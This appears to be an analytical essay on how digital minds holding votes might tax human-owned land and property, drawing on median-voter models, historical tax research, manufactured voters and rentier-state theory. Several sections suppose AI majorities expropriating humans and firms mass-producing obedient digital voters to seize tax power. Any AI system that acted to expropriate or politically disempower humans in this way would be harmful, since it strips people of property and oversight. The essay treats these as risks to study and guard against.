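In 1981, Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published a standard economic model of how far a majority will tax a richer minority. In the model, the government taxes everyone at the same rate and pays the revenue out equally. The median voter's preferred rate wins, with as many voters wanting a higher rate as a lower one.

Their model is about earnings, but a simple version works for income from property. Let *m* be the median voter's income from property as a fraction of the average, and *e* the percentage by which the tax base grows when the share that owners keep rises by 1 per cent. For every dollar that a higher tax takes from the average person, the median voter pays *m* dollars. The voter gets back a dollar, minus the revenue lost because the base shrinks, which is *et*/(1 − *t*). Gains and losses balance when

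t = (1 − m)/(1 − m + e).

The table gives the tax rate, as a share of the income from the property, that a selfish median voter would choose.

| What is taxed | Median voter has 80% of the average | 10% of the average | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, in fixed supply (*e* = 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Assets that respond slowly (*e* = 0.5) | 29% | 64% | 67% |
| Assets that move easily (*e* = 3) | 6% | 23% | 25% |

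A median voter who owns less than the average amount of land would want to tax away all the rent, as George did, because a higher tax on land never shrinks the tax base. For other assets, the result depends on how wealth is spread among digital minds. If nearly all of them lived at subsistence, as in Hanson's scenario, *m* would be close to zero. If they owned roughly equal shares and humans owned very little, the median voter would have about the average wealth and would gain almost nothing from the tax.

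### Why real majorities take less

Most human electorates have far more people with below-average wealth than above-average wealth, yet they don't tax away all land rent. The economic historian Peter Lindert coined the term "Robin Hood paradox" for a related pattern, that governments redistribute least where inequality is greatest. Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors found in 2015 that democracy raises tax revenue but has no reliable effect on inequality. In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, even though only billionaires would have paid the tax.

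In a 1998 article, John Roemer offered an explanation of why the poor do not expropriate the rich. Voters care about things besides money, such as religion. If a second issue matters enough, parties compete for voters with moderate views on it. When those voters are richer than average, both parties may offer low taxes, even though most people would gain from high ones. Digital minds might disagree strongly about copying, deletion or how fast a mind may run. If the minds with moderate views on copying also owned property, parties might avoid taxing it heavily. This would protect humans along with other owners as long as the tax applied to all owners, but not if the second issue was how to treat humans.

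In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared 20 countries over two centuries and found that neither wider voting rights nor growing inequality reliably led to heavy taxes on the rich. Rates rose most during wars fought by mass armies, when voters accepted the argument that if the state conscripted poor men, it should tax the rich more, especially those who profited from the war. The top rate of Britain's estate duty, for example, doubled between 1914 and 1919.

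If the same is true of digital voters, humans have more reason to worry about owing them something than about being outnumbered. Digital minds that had worked for years without pay while their human owners collected the profits could demand compensation on much the same grounds. Paying AIs wages early on, as Assadi and Salib both propose, would weaken that demand.

### Restraint that has to last

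Even a restrained majority might change its mind, and fast minds have more opportunities to do so. Caplan estimated that a 0.5 per cent risk in each em generation adds up to about 40 per cent in one human year. He also claims on Econlib that humans are therefore likely to be wiped out one year into the em era. By his figures, this is slightly less likely than not after one year, but the risk reaches 63 per cent after two.

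The total depends heavily on whether the risk falls as institutions age. If the risk halved every ten generations, the total would never exceed about 10 per cent. Filan worried about the opposite pattern, in which no AI is likely to expropriate anyone, but the first to try gives the others less reason to hold back. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police each other.

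Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that human security requires extremely stable peace and economic protections. If wars, revolutions and expropriations keep happening at their historical frequency, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in a lifetime.

Taxes differ from the events in Caplan's calculation because a later legislature can lower them. A bad tax that lasted one em generation would be over in a few days of human time, before most bills had arrived. The danger is greater if the tax is due immediately, or if each generation raises the rate a little.

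### Voters made to order

Someone could create a digital majority deliberately, without waiting for ordinary population growth. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

Suppose 8 billion humans have all the votes and land earns $8 trillion a year in rent. A company that could create slightly more than 8 billion obedient digital voters for $100 each would spend about $800 billion to control the taxes on that rent. It would recover the money in just over a month if it taxed away all the rent and kept the revenue. Humans could respond by paying for digital voters who opposed the tax. If both sides did this, the side that could afford more voters would win, and political power would start to depend on wealth. Humans who were still rich could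 keep control despite being outnumbered, though each election would cost more than the last.

Copying also makes voters poorer. If a mind with ten times the average wealth divides it equally among 100 copies, each has about a tenth of the average, so one voter who would lose from a property tax becomes 100 who would gain. This would not happen if the copies owned their property jointly and shared one vote, much as they might share one dividend.

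Limits on copies' votes need a justification that digital minds could accept. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same abilities and experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. But they think practical reasons can override this and justify treating such beings differently in law. Their example is restricting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, so that nobody gains by making them. Digital minds would benefit from such a rule too, since manufactured voters could outvote them as easily as they could outvote humans.

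### Digital landowners as allies

A uniform land tax would divide digital minds by how much land they own. In a hypothetical society of 1,000 members, 10 humans own a fifth of the land, 90 digital minds own the rest and 900 digital minds own none. The government taxes land and shares the revenue equally among all members. The table compares a tax on all land, which raises $1,000, with the same tax on only the land owned by humans, which raises $200.

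| Group | Net result of taxing all land | Net result of taxing human land only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 humans | Lose $190 | Lose $198 |
| 90 digital landowners | Lose $710 | Gain $18 |
| 900 landless digital minds | Gain $900 | Gain $180 |

Landless digital minds gain five times as much from the general tax, because most of the land belongs to other digital minds. Those digital landowners lose more in total than humans do, so they have good reason to pay for a campaign against the tax, which would give humans wealthy allies.

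If the tax looked likely to pass, digital landowners might abandon their human allies and offer the landless a compromise that taxed only human land. A constitutional requirement that taxes treat humans and digital minds alike would prohibit that deal. It would protect humans partly because courts could enforce it, and partly because digital landowners would have to defend human property in order to defend their own.

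### When the tax keeps humans solvent

The same taxes could support humans who had lost their wages, as long as humans had a secure claim on the revenue. Suppose the law reserves half of it for them. While humans own 60 per cent of the land and capital, they pay 60 cents of each dollar collected and receive 50, a loss of 10 cents. Once their share has fallen to 5 per cent, they pay 5 cents and still receive 50, a gain of 45 cents. If AIs come to own most property, as Assadi expects, a tax that costs humans money when they introduce it could later provide most of their income.

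Property taxes already apply to owners that are not human, as a reader of Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out in reply to an article that listed property tax among the taxes only humans pay. Companies generally owe it on their land and buildings, and often on machinery. If humans lost their holdings to companies run by AIs, governments could still collect the tax from the new owners. Whoever controlled the spending would decide whether any of the money reached humans.

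Political scientists have long worried that a government that doesn't need its citizens' money has less reason to bargain with them, or to keep them healthy and educated. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran and other oil exporters as rentier states, which live on payments from abroad and need to tax their people very little. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the idea to AI in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, arguing that if AI systems produce most of the revenue, governments and companies lose much of their reason to invest in people.

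The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tend to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over a much longer period, found no such effect in 2011. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that humans would do best to secure their votes and their claim on the revenue while governments still depend on their work.

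Even a stable democracy can cut a popular payment. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans could vote the governor out, but humans under a digital majority could be outvoted. If they lived on a tax-funded dividend and kept no property of their own, they would depend on the majority's goodwill to keep the dividend, just as they had depended on it to keep their property.
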